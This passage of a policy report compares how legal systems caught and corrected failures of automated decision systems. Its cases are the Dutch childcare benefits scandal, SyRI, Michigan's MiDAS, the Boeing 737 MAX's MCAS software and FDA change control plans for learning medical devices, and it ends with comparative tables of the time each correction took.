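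It also found that the office often skipped a step required by law. If an applicant did not answer a request for documents, staff had to send a reminder before stopping the allowance. In the childcare sample, 221 people picked by the model had sent no reply or an incomplete one, and only 71 of them got a reminder. In the comparison group, 14 of 197 got one. Dutch parents could lose money for not replying, much as claimants in Michigan did, even though a person was handling the file.

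When the office compared the lists, only about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model had selected were also recognised as victims of the childcare affair, so most victims had come to the office's attention in other ways. The model made a harsh system more dangerous for vulnerable people, but the system would have done great damage without it.

### From the court ruling to the repair bill

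In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and ruled that parents who had paid part of their share were entitled to a proportional allowance, and that the office could reclaim less where full recovery would be disproportionate. The family in the example would now owe about €270. Parliament had not changed the relevant law, so the court could have interpreted it this way years earlier.

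*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, blamed ministers and officials for the harsh enforcement, parliament for passing a law that left so little room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding the strict reading of it. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. An election was already due two months later, and Rutte stayed in office after it.

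The data protection authority had ruled in 2020 that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021, and another €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. These fines moved money from one part of the state to another and were tiny compared with the cost of compensation.

About 69,600 parents applied for compensation, according to a progress report on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications site, and the authorities have recognised more than 40,000 as victims. About 60% of recognised victims received the minimum payment of €30,000 after a full assessment. The total budget was €11.3 billion in March 2026, according to the government's answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), and was nearing €12 billion by October, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire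 Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

Some of that money may have gone to the wrong people. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If the estimate is right, almost half of the recognised victims should not have qualified. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and that the mistakes delayed help for real victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back.

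The government hopes to finish by the end of 2027, but a foundation that helps parents claim further damages was handling about 300 cases a month in September and needed to handle at least 675. The cost may also grow after a court in The Hague ruled on 25 November 2026 that the state had acted unlawfully towards one victim's children, because it could have foreseen that years of debt collection would harm them (van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). Members of parliament have asked the government to respond.

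### SyRI and the algorithm register

A Dutch court had stopped a different system in February 2020. System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined tax, benefit, housing and other records from several government bodies to flag people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights organisations sued, joined by a trade union and two well-known writers.

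The District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret and had not told people that SyRI had flagged them. Nobody outside the government could check whether the system discriminated, so the court could not find the intrusion justified. The state did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

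The SyRI plaintiffs challenged the legislation itself, so they did not need to prove that the system had wrongly accused a particular person, and one judgment ended it for everybody. Bauserman could not sue until the state had taken his tax refund. SyRI was also easier to find than the childcare model, because campaigners could read the rules parliament had passed for it. The childcare model was an internal office tool, and few outsiders knew how it worked.

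The government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, which makes such tools easier to discover. Public bodies use it to describe each algorithm's purpose, the data it uses and how staff use the results. Publication was voluntary at the start, and each body writes its own entries. An accurate entry for the childcare model would have disclosed the use of nationality, and somebody would probably have challenged it long before 2018. An entry would not have helped with the all-or-nothing rule, because that rule was never secret.

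Agencies also have to know which algorithms they have. For *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) interviewed eleven Dutch public bodies about the tools they use to select people or companies for checks. Many were still making an inventory of their tools, and most did not yet explicitly test for indirect discrimination in their regular reviews.

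### What a right to human review would have changed

Michigan is an unusual case in which the effect of human involvement can be measured, because staff had taken part in some of the cases that the agency later reviewed. According to an account in the records of the Maryland General Assembly, the algorithm alone made 40,195 fraud findings, of which 85% were wrong. Those errors account for about 34,000 of the 44,000 findings that the agency reversed. The other 10,000 or so must have come from the roughly 22,000 cases with some staff involvement, which implies an error rate of about 45% in those cases.

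Human involvement seems to have cut the error rate by almost half, but the rate was still very high. The comparison is rough because staff may have handled different kinds of cases than the automated system did, and may have done very little in some of them.

A careful reviewer would probably have cleared Martin by adding up two weeks' pay. But if someone had never seen the questionnaire, a reviewer would have had the same evidence as the computer, a mismatch and no reply, unless the reviewer also had to contact the person. A federal court agreement in January 2017 addressed both problems by barring the agency from collecting on the old findings until staff had reviewed each case and sent a new notice. Even after human review became compulsory for fraud accusations, a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that people still called every day with problems like the earlier ones.

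Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has generally prohibited fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The childcare model would easily have complied if the only question were who made the final decision, because staff examined every application it selected. But they had to apply a rule that turned small gaps into large debts, and an extra reviewer would have had to apply the same rule.

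The staff who reviewed the applications did not know their scores or why the model had picked them. There is a good reason to withhold this information, because a reviewer who sees a high score may go looking for something wrong. But it also meant that reviewers checking individual files could not notice that the model was using nationality.

New applicants were harmed before any review, because once the model picked an application, payment stopped until staff had dealt with it, sometimes for several months. In 2024 the data protection authority advised that agencies need no special legislation for automated selection if its consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. The childcare model would probably not have met that condition. Meaningful intervention is also hard to define. An official interviewed by Drouen and colleagues pointed out that human intervention can amount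 to initialling whatever the computer has decided.

With SyRI, too, officials had to investigate before anyone lost a benefit. A right to ask for human review would have been of little use to people who did not know the system had flagged them.

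## Products that change after approval: the Boeing 737 MAX and learning medical devices

Regulators assess aircraft and many medical devices before anyone can sell them, but their approval covers only the design they assessed. Boeing made one piece of the 737 MAX's flight-control software much more powerful after its first safety assessment, and key documents still described the weaker version. Medical software that learns from new data raises the same problem more often, because its makers expect to keep changing it. US law now lets them get some of these changes approved in advance.

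### How the 737 MAX got its certificate

An airliner needs two kinds of approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A type certificate approves the design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that each finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. The FAA first certified the 737's design in 1967. The MAX, which it approved in March 2017, was the twelfth variation on that design, so Boeing needed only an amended type certificate.

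Under the FAA's changed product rule, a manufacturer that amends a design must show that the changed parts, and any parts those changes affect, meet the current safety rules or qualify for an exception. It doesn't have to reassess the rest. This saves a lot of work on parts that have been safe in service for decades.

Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private individuals, and most other countries' regulators also delegate, because they would struggle to employ the same expertise themselves. Boeing paid these employees, known as authorized representatives, but they acted for the FAA when they decided whether a design complied with its rules. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020),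 a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### How MCAS grew

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position on the wing, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. If the nose rises too far, the wings stall, meaning they lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

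Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots would rarely fly. It activated only if the aircraft was turning or pulling up hard and a sensor measured a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved a version of MCAS that worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as the earlier version could. The low-speed version could not require a hard manoeuvre as a condition for activation, so a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was now enough to activate it.

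The FAA certified the aircraft a year later, so it had time to assess the new version. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider speed range many times, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded software work during test flights. But nobody updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the change, and Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, later told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

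The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. An earlier version that Boeing had built for a military tanker used at least two, could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the controls. In December 2015, one of Boeing's authorized representatives asked whether the MAX version was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. When the question of faulty data came up again the following June, an engineer wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

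### The four-second assumption

Boeing accepted a single sensor for MCAS because it expected pilots to cope with a false activation. FAA guidance for test flights typically allowed a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to respond, and Boeing assumed the same four seconds in its design. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move 1.08 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. The calculation appears in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

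At that rate, a single false activation under the old 0.6-degree limit would have ended after just over two seconds, even if the pilot did nothing. Under the new limit, it could last more than nine seconds. The redesign therefore made the aircraft's safety depend much more on how quickly the pilot reacted.

Boeing already had evidence that four seconds might not be enough. In simulator tests in November 2012, the stabiliser kept moving until the pilot stopped it. One pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. No rule required Boeing to share the finding with the FAA, and the House committee found no sign that the company did.

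The FAA's figures were also weak. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported them, and a NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for events the pilots expected. The assumption treated a false activation as a familiar fault, a runaway stabiliser on its own. In practice, a failed sensor set off several apparently unrelated warnings at once, and pilots had to work out which to deal with first.

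Pilots also had to do this without knowing MCAS existed. Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required that training. With 200 aircraft on firm order, this would have cost Boeing at least $200 million. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training, and an authorized representative agreed.

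About three hours after managers approved the redesign in March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.

### Two crashes in five months

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor that a mechanic had just fitted. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings but did not mention using the cutout switches.

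A different crew flew the same aircraft the next morning as flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser, but let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, and MCAS activated four times. Flight data suggest that the crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the FAA had advised, but could not turn the stabiliser by hand at that speed and switched the power back on. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

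The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so, and did not let it fly again until November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once per event, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Pilots must also train in a simulator.

Both airlines faced allegations of poor maintenance, and Lion Air had a bad safety record. But sensors of this kind often fail or get damaged, and an airliner should be able to survive the loss of one.

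### How the aircraft could comply and still be unsafe

After the Lion Air crash, an FAA draft review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but no violations of the rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review likewise found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding that the MAX needed only an amended certificate. Christopher Hart, its chair, warned that as systems become more complex, complying with every rule may not make an aircraft safe.

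The panel found that the changed product rule did not require anyone to reassess the MAX's angle-of-attack sensors, because they were the same as on the previous 737 and none of the MAX's changes affected them. On the earlier model, a bad reading had mainly produced false warnings, but on the MAX it could push the nose down. The panel recommended that future reviews also cover any existing part that can affect a new one. It added that the guidance on when a design needs a new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not treat software changes as substantial.

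The two inquiries disagreed about delegation. The House committee thought the FAA had delegated too much and that authorized representatives had a conflict of interest. The international panel thought even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. But it found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing may have had too few specialists, and that some of its engineers had little experience with key parts of the aircraft.

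The panel is probably right that the amount of delegation was not the main problem. The FAA had originally kept the approval of two important safety analyses that covered MCAS. It handed Boeing the first in December 2016 and the second in January 2017, two months before it certified the aircraft. FAA engineers had therefore handled both documents and still missed the danger, because information about MCAS was scattered across documents and teams. Keeping more of the work at the FAA would not have helped much if its engineers were still reading an out-of-date description.

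But the conflict of interest was real. At least four authorized representatives knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another representative accepted Boeing's plan to wait until 2020 to fix an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had discovered in August 2017 that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, but kept delivering them. The FAA had not required the alert for safety, but it was part of the approved design, so every aircraft should have had a working one.

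### The 2020 Act and delegation in 2026

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Its main changes address the ways in which information about MCAS failed to reach the FAA:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command.
- If the failure of a design feature could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of that feature, except for routine tasks.
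- The FAA must approve the individual employees whom a manufacturer chooses to act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work risk civil penalties.

Under these rules, Boeing would have had to tell the FAA what MCAS could do, and FAA specialists would probably have examined the four-second assumption. The second requirement still relies on someone recognising that a failure could be hazardous, and Boeing's assessment had not rated a false MCAS activation as serious enough to require a second sensor.

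The Act also required the FAA to re-examine how it amends old certificates, and required any airliner certified after December 2022 to have a modern crew-alerting system. Two more versions of the MAX missed that deadline. Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safety features across the MAX fleet. By then airlines had ordered many of these aircraft, and a different alerting system would have meant new training for pilots who also flew the existing MAX.

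In July 2026 the FAA restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The agency had taken over that work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing and FAA inspectors had been doing the work in alternate weeks since September 2025 and had reached similar findings. Alternating was a sensible test of delegation because it compared the company's results with the regulator's on similar aircraft.

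These certificates concern finished aircraft. The final checks could catch a loose panel or perhaps an alert that didn't work, but they would not have caught the fault in MCAS, which was in the design. Boeing employees still do design certification work for the FAA, which in 2025 renewed the company's general authority to act on its behalf for another three years.

### Why device law suited learning software badly

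The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has long required manufacturers to return for another review before making a significant change to a device. According to *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, each such change normally needs a new submission, whichever of the three main routes to market the device took. Most devices that need review get clearance by showing that they are similar to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use a process called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

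Requiring a new clearance for each significant change works well for a hip implant that its maker redesigns every few years, but badly for software that improves with new data. Suppose a company retrains an image-reading tool every month and each new version counts as a significant change. The FDA aims to decide on most clearances within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer, so the company would usually have three versions under review at once, and each would be three versions out of date by the time the company could release it.

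Manufacturers mostly avoided the problem by locking their models, so that the same image always produced the same answer. Locking makes a model easier to test and makes it easier to hold someone responsible for it. But it also gives manufacturers a reason to leave known weaknesses alone, because fixing them means more paperwork and delay.

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper proposing that manufacturers describe in advance what they expected to change and how they would keep the changes safe. In December 2022 Congress gave this idea a clear legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, later changes that follow it do not need another submission. Section 515C covers all kinds of devices, including those without AI.

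The FDA issued draft guidance on change control plans for machine-learning devices in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), in December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the final version covers AI more broadly but otherwise changed little. The FDA reissued it in August 2025, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025). The EU's AI Act similarly allows for changes that a provider has specified in advance.

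### A plan for new scanners

The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned modifications; a method for developing, testing and releasing them; and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

A company sells software that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The FDA authorised it for three models of X-ray machine. On images from these machines, it flags 92% of collapsed lungs (its sensitivity) and leaves 88% of images without one unflagged (its specificity). Hospitals are buying newer machines that produce sharper images, and the company wants to retrain the software to read them.

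The described modification is narrow. The company may retrain the software on adult chest X-rays from additional machines, but it may not change the condition the software looks for, the patients it covers, or how doctors use the results.

**The protocol** sets the test before anyone sees the results. For each new machine, the company must collect 200 images with a collapsed lung and 200 without, from hospitals that supplied no training data. Three radiologists label the images. To allow for chance, the company calculates a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (a range of plausible values for the true figure), and the lower end must be above 85%. Specificity must be at least 86%. On the original machines, neither sensitivity nor specificity may fall by more than one percentage point.

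If the retrained software finds 184 of the 200 collapsed lungs, its measured sensitivity is 92% and the interval runs from about 88% to 96%, so it passes. If the company had tested only 50 such images and the software found 46, the measured sensitivity would still be 92%, but the interval would start at about 84.5%. The software would fail because the test was too small to rule out poor sensitivity.

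**The impact assessment** weighs the benefits of the change against its risks. The main risk here is that the software gets better on new machines and worse on old ones. Small hospitals might keep their old machines for another decade, so the company must test both. It must also consider the combined effect of several updates. If ten updates each lowered sensitivity by one percentage point, it could fall from 92% to 82%, so a careful plan would require comparing every update with both the previous version and the one the FDA first authorised.

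The table shows what the company could do after different results.

| Result | What the company may do |
|---|---|
| Passes on the new machine, with no loss on the old ones | Release the update, record the tests and tell users what has changed |
| Passes on the new machine, but sensitivity on the old ones falls from 92% to 87% | Keep the update off the market and try again |
| Passes only if the company lowers the 85% threshold | Ask the FDA to authorise a different plan |
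| Passes, but the company also wants to use it for children | Make a new submission |

The FDA's reviewers can judge the thresholds when nobody has a financial stake in a particular update. Boeing's engineers were deciding what to tell the FAA about MCAS while the company was trying to keep to a production schedule. If the FAA had authorised MCAS under a similar plan, with a 0.6-degree limit, the increase to 2.5 degrees would automatically have required a new review.

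### Devices that get worse without changing

An older device benefits from a plan only if its manufacturer applies for one. The FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices by the time Congress passed section 515C, and many of them have probably run for years on the model they were sold with.

Even a locked model can gradually lose accuracy as patients, equipment or medical practice come to differ from the data it learned from, a problem called performance drift. In a study published in 2017, Sharon Davis and colleagues used 2003 records from American veterans' hospitals to build models that predict kidney injury in hospital patients, then tested them on records from the following nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated that risk. A hospital that treated everyone above a fixed level of predicted risk would have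 treated more and more people unnecessarily, and it would have missed the problem if it had checked only the ranking.

Drift can also be sudden. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital turned off a tool that warned of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients so much that the tool was giving too many false alerts. The FDA had not reviewed that tool, but a reviewed one could have failed in the same way.

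In 2025 Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA and found that 60, about 6%, had been involved in 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests inadequate initial testing more than drift. But recalls are a poor measure of drift because somebody has to notice a problem first, and a device that misses slightly more cases each year may never attract attention.

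Predetermined plans cover only changes the manufacturer foresaw. This is a weak objection to how they handle updates, because any significant change outside the plan still needs a new submission, as it did before such plans existed. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide when they need a new submission.

The objection is stronger when a planned update has an effect that nobody thought to test. The X-ray software might pass every threshold and still do worse on patients with pacemakers if the plan did not require the company to check those patients separately. Similarly, a plan for MCAS might well have limited how far it could move the stabiliser and required thorough testing with accurate sensor readings, but no testing with false ones.

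A plan also permits updates but does not necessarily require them. In the X-ray example, the company has to run the tests only when it wants to release a new version. If it stops retraining the device, the device's sensitivity could fall from 92% to 80% as hospitals replace their machines, and the company would never fail a test. Section 515C lets the FDA require manufacturers to notify the agency when a device does not work as intended under its plan, but the manufacturer has to detect the problem first. To detect it, the X-ray company would need a steady supply of recent X-rays from hospitals and a reliable diagnosis for each patient.

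## What the cases share and where they differ

Australian government lawyers doubted Robodebt's legality five years before a court order ended it, while American regulators changed the trading rules 35 days after the Flash Crash. The gap depends partly on who had the power to stop each system and partly on which event one counts from.

### The cases side by side

In the table, a correction is the first legally binding step that stopped a failure or changed the rule behind it, so internal memos and promises do not count. In the Prodigy row, the failure is the 1995 ruling that made moderation risky.

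| Case | What the rulebook assumed | What the system did | Who noticed first | First warning to correction | Who bore the loss | Legal instrument | Did it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Dangerous falls are slow and show up in the index | Trading programs ran out of buyers within minutes | A senator, in general terms | 293 days | Investors whose bad trades stood | Automatic limits on single shares | In part, in August 2015 |
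| Prodigy | Whoever edits has read everything | Carried 60,000 posts a day, mostly unread | Prodigy, on losing in court | 260 days | Online services, then people libelled online | Immunity | Yes, after FOSTA |
| Recommendation feeds | Services host what users post | Chose what each user saw | A dissenting judge | Over 7 years, unfinished | Users and their families | Liability and settlements | Still in dispute |
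| Robodebt | An officer checks each fortnight's pay | Billed people on averaged pay | Government lawyers | 5 years | Recipients, then taxpayers | Court order, then public inquiry | Yes, in unlawful benefit cancellations |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Someone judges whether a claimant meant to deceive | Treated mismatches and silence as fraud | The agency, from its own records | At least 2 years 5 months | Claimants | Court agreement, then damages | Complaints continued |
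| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents without full proof deserve nothing | Sent more poor and foreign families for checks | The National Ombudsman | 2 years 2 months | Parents, then taxpayers | Court ruling | Not under the new reading |
| 737 MAX | Unchanged parts stay as safe as before | Let one bad sensor push the nose down | Boeing's test pilots | 6 years 4 months | 346 people killed, and their families | Grounding and re-approval | No further MCAS crash |
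| Learning medical devices | A device stays as approved | Could improve monthly, or lose accuracy while locked | Manufacturers and the FDA | 3 years 8 months | Patients, to an unknown extent | Advance approval of changes | Drift continues |

In most of these cases, the law had relied on a practical limit to contain mistakes. A market fall took hours, an officer could review only so many files a year, and a bad sensor could do little more than set off false warnings. Automation removed that limit, but the law stayed the same. The Dutch case fits this pattern least well, because staff made every decision and the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families even without computers.

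The intervals run between these dates:

| Case | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | 21 August 2009, Senator Ted Kaufman's letter to the SEC | 10 June 2010, SEC approves single-share pauses |
| Prodigy | 24 May 1995, court ruling | 8 February 1996, Section 230 becomes law |
| Recommendation feeds | July 2019, Judge Katzmann's partial dissent | No correction binding all services by December 2026 |
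| Robodebt | November 2014, legal advice | 27 November 2019, court orders in Amato's case |
| Michigan's MiDAS | August 2014 at the latest, records show a data fault | January 2017, court agreement halts collection |
| Dutch childcare benefits | August 2017, Ombudsman's criticism | October 2019, Council of State changes its reading |
| 737 MAX | November 2012, ten-second simulator test | March 2019, FAA grounds the aircraft |
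| Learning medical devices | April 2019, FDA discussion paper | December 2022, section 515C |

The Robodebt date comes from the Law Society Journal, which puts the first legal advice against income averaging in November 2014. Some of the intervals are much shorter if counted from a later event. For example, the 737 MAX interval is 135 days if counted from the first crash, instead of more than six years.

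### Why some corrections came sooner

Obvious harm seems to explain only some of the differences in how quickly authorities responded. The SEC (2010) approved the pauses in share trading 35 days after the Flash Crash, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days after its second accident. But the FAA had let the aircraft fly for more than four months after the first accident killed 189 people. Robodebt fits this explanation even less well, since it lasted almost three years after the press exposed it.

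Regulators and legislators also sometimes acted without a disaster to prompt them. The SEC proposed the Market Access Rule in January 2010, before the Flash Crash. That same month, its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) asked the public whether SEC rules had kept pace with trading technology. Congress passed section 515C without a famous device failure. A quick response can also be poor, as with the steamboat law of 1838.

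The power of the people harmed explains some of the remaining differences. The best evidence is that Congress left people libelled online with no way to make a service remove a post in 1996, but gave copyright owners a takedown procedure two years later. Michigan counts against this explanation, because unemployed claimants had little influence, yet the agency stopped issuing fraud findings without human checks less than two years after MiDAS went into service. Dutch parents were often poor too, yet the government has now budgeted far more for them than anyone paid investors who sold at half price in the Flash Crash, although that money came late. Power seems to affect the kind of remedy people get more than how soon they get it.

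Whether the state ran the system or only regulated it made little difference to how quickly it was corrected. The three benefit systems took between two and five years to correct, while the other cases ranged from 260 days to more than seven years. But running the system gave the Australian government more ways to avoid a ruling, such as cancelling Madeleine Masterton's debt after she sued. According to the University of Sydney (2023), the same tactic nearly ended Deanna Amato's case, which went ahead only because the government would not agree to pay her interest. Private companies can also avoid a precedent by settling, as Character Technologies and Google did with Megan Garcia. The clearest exception among the state-run systems is the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI, which a single judgment ended for everyone.

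A quick correction did not require good records. The SEC approved the share pauses months before investigators had published a full account of the crash, and its information had been poor even before then. In a November 2009 letter quoted in Vote Smart's *Unusual Market Activity*, Kaufman had complained that the agency was "blind" to high-frequency trading. Australian officials, by contrast, had the tax data, the power to demand pay records and their own lawyers' advice. Boeing had recorded its alarming simulator result in six documents, but these did no good while they stayed inside the organisation.

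Records matter more when it is time to repair the damage. Michigan could re-examine tens of thousands of cases because it still had the files. Australia had not labelled its Robodebts, so staff had to search debt files by hand for suspiciously steady earnings to find out how many had reached the tribunal (Carney, 2026, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

A combination of conditions fits the cases better than any of the four explanations alone. Correction came quickly when someone knew about the failure, had the power to stop it for everybody, and could do so at a bearable cost. The SEC could try a five-minute pause. The FAA could ground an aircraft, but it had not seen Boeing's simulator result, and grounding a new airliner is expensive. Australian tribunal members understood averaging but could correct only one debt at a time. It is easy to fit an explanation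 to eight cases after the event, so this one needs testing on others.

### What each instrument needs

| Instrument | What it needs | A case where that was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit | A danger that someone can measure as it happens, and a well-chosen number | The market-wide halts of May 2010 watched only the index |
| Duty on whoever grants access | A gatekeeper able to see and block every action | Knight's position limit could not block an order |
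| Immunity | Somebody else the victim can sue | Kenneth Zeran could not identify the hoaxer |
| Liability | Proof of fault and cause, and enough time to sue | Michigan's six-month limit |
| Individual appeal | People who appeal, and rulings that change other cases | Robodebt rulings bound nobody else |
| Public inquiry | Power to demand documents, and a government willing to start one | Robodebt's inquiry began after averaging had ended |
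| Re-approval | A regulator that hears about the change | Boeing's documents described the weaker MCAS |

Of these responses, only an automatic limit can take effect during a crash that lasts half an hour. But it is useless where nobody can measure the harm as it happens, as with libel and most wrongful debts.

The TRADE's *SEC seeks ‘naked’ access ban, market structure comments* reports that Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, compared a broker letting a customer trade unchecked to someone lending their car to a friend without a licence. She said the new rule would require the owner to sit in the car and make sure the driver obeyed the rules. Knight's program sent about 1,500 orders a second, too fast for a person to check, so a broker would also need automatic controls to stop orders.

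Liability is hard to assign when nobody can say whose mistake caused the harm. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* gives the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian. The software had failed to classify her as a pedestrian crossing the street, but prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel, not the company.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) points to an old doctrine that makes proof easier by letting a court presume negligence when an accident is of a kind that normally doesn't happen without it. In 2013 a court let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the exact software bug. The doctrine would have been little help after the Flash Crash, when many firms had each acted sensibly.

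Individual appeals did little against Robodebt. Carney estimates that the government raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and that only one debt in 2,000 reached outside review. Kyrou counted 545 tribunal rulings on averaging, which would put the rate at about one in 1,450.

Australia's new tribunal first referred a recurring problem to the revived Administrative Review Council in December 2024, about how the department had assigned people's earnings to particular fortnights. The council declined to investigate, although officials suspended debt recovery fairly promptly. But Carney notes that the tribunal did not detect the unlawful benefit cancellations that began in April 2022. The department found those itself, very late. A tribunal reviews only the cases people bring to it, so it will miss errors that few people challenge.

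A public inquiry can find what appeals miss, but whether one is held depends on politics. The incoming government had made the Robodebt inquiry an election commitment, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Former Senator Kaufman was still asking Congress for an independent commission five years after the Flash Crash, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Former Senator Calls on Congress to Investigate ‘Flash Crash’* (2015).

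Compelling people to answer questions can also make it harder to punish them. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated the six people Holmes had referred to it and published its findings in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). It found that Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services official, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It judged both acts to be corrupt conduct, but found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors. The admissible evidence was too weak, partly because key admissions made during the investigation could not be used in a criminal court.

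Re-approval depends on information that companies have reasons to keep to themselves. CSIS describes one way to address this in American aviation, where manufacturers and airlines send incident reports to Mitre, a non-profit research organisation, which circulates them anonymously. A government scheme for sharing information about cybersecurity threats was less successful, as many companies joined but few shared anything useful.

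### Selection and hindsight

These cases are famous because something went wrong, and historians rarely study the systems that worked, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often rulebooks fail. The learning devices are a partial exception, since the law changed before any scandal, but including them does not make the sample representative. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) makes a similar criticism of research on slow rulemaking, where a case study may attribute a delay to the wrong cause.

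The table cannot include failures that nobody noticed or corrected, so the typical time to correction is probably longer than the intervals it shows.

Comparisons within a single case are rough, but they depend less on which disasters became well known. On 6 May 2010, a pause stopped all trading in the E-mini, which recovered before many shares that had no pause. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when staff had helped make them.

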